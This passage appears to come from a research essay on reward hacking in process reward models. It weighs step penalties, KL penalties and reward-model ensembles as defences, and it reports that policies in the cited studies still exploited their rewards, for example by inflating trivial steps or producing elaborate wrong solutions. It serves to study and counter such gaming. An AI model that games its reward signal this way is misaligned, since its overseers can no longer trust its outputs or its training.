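A penalty for each step would counter step inflation, but its size is hard to set. In the example with three correct steps out of four, the first trivial step adds 0.05 to the reward, so the penalty has to exceed 0.05 to remove the incentive. A penalty that large would subtract more than 0.5 from the reward for a correct ten-step solution and encourage the policy to merge steps or leave out necessary ones. Rahman and colleagues mention step penalties as a protection against both inflation and merging, but don't define the penalties or report how much they help. The penalty for surplus features in the access-control experiment was easier to justify, because exact software determined which features were unnecessary.

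A penalty on the KL divergence discourages all large changes to the policy. Rahman and colleagues used a penalty with a weight of 0.001, as did the study of PRMs with and without human labels, but the policies in both studies still exploited their rewards. A larger weight might have prevented this, but it would also have slowed useful learning.

Combining several scorers is another possible safeguard. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that combining ordinary reward models reduced overoptimization, for example when they used the lowest score from the group. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses but did not test this.

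The benefit would depend on whether the PRMs make different mistakes. Two PRMs that estimate step validity might both accept a harmless opening sentence. A PRM that accurately estimated prefix value would reject that sentence if the policy had almost no chance of reaching the right answer from there. A validity PRM might in turn catch errors in the elaborate but wrong solutions that the Skywork PRM rewarded. Taking the lower of the value and validity scores could block both exploits, but the policy might still learn to produce outputs that both PRMs overrate.
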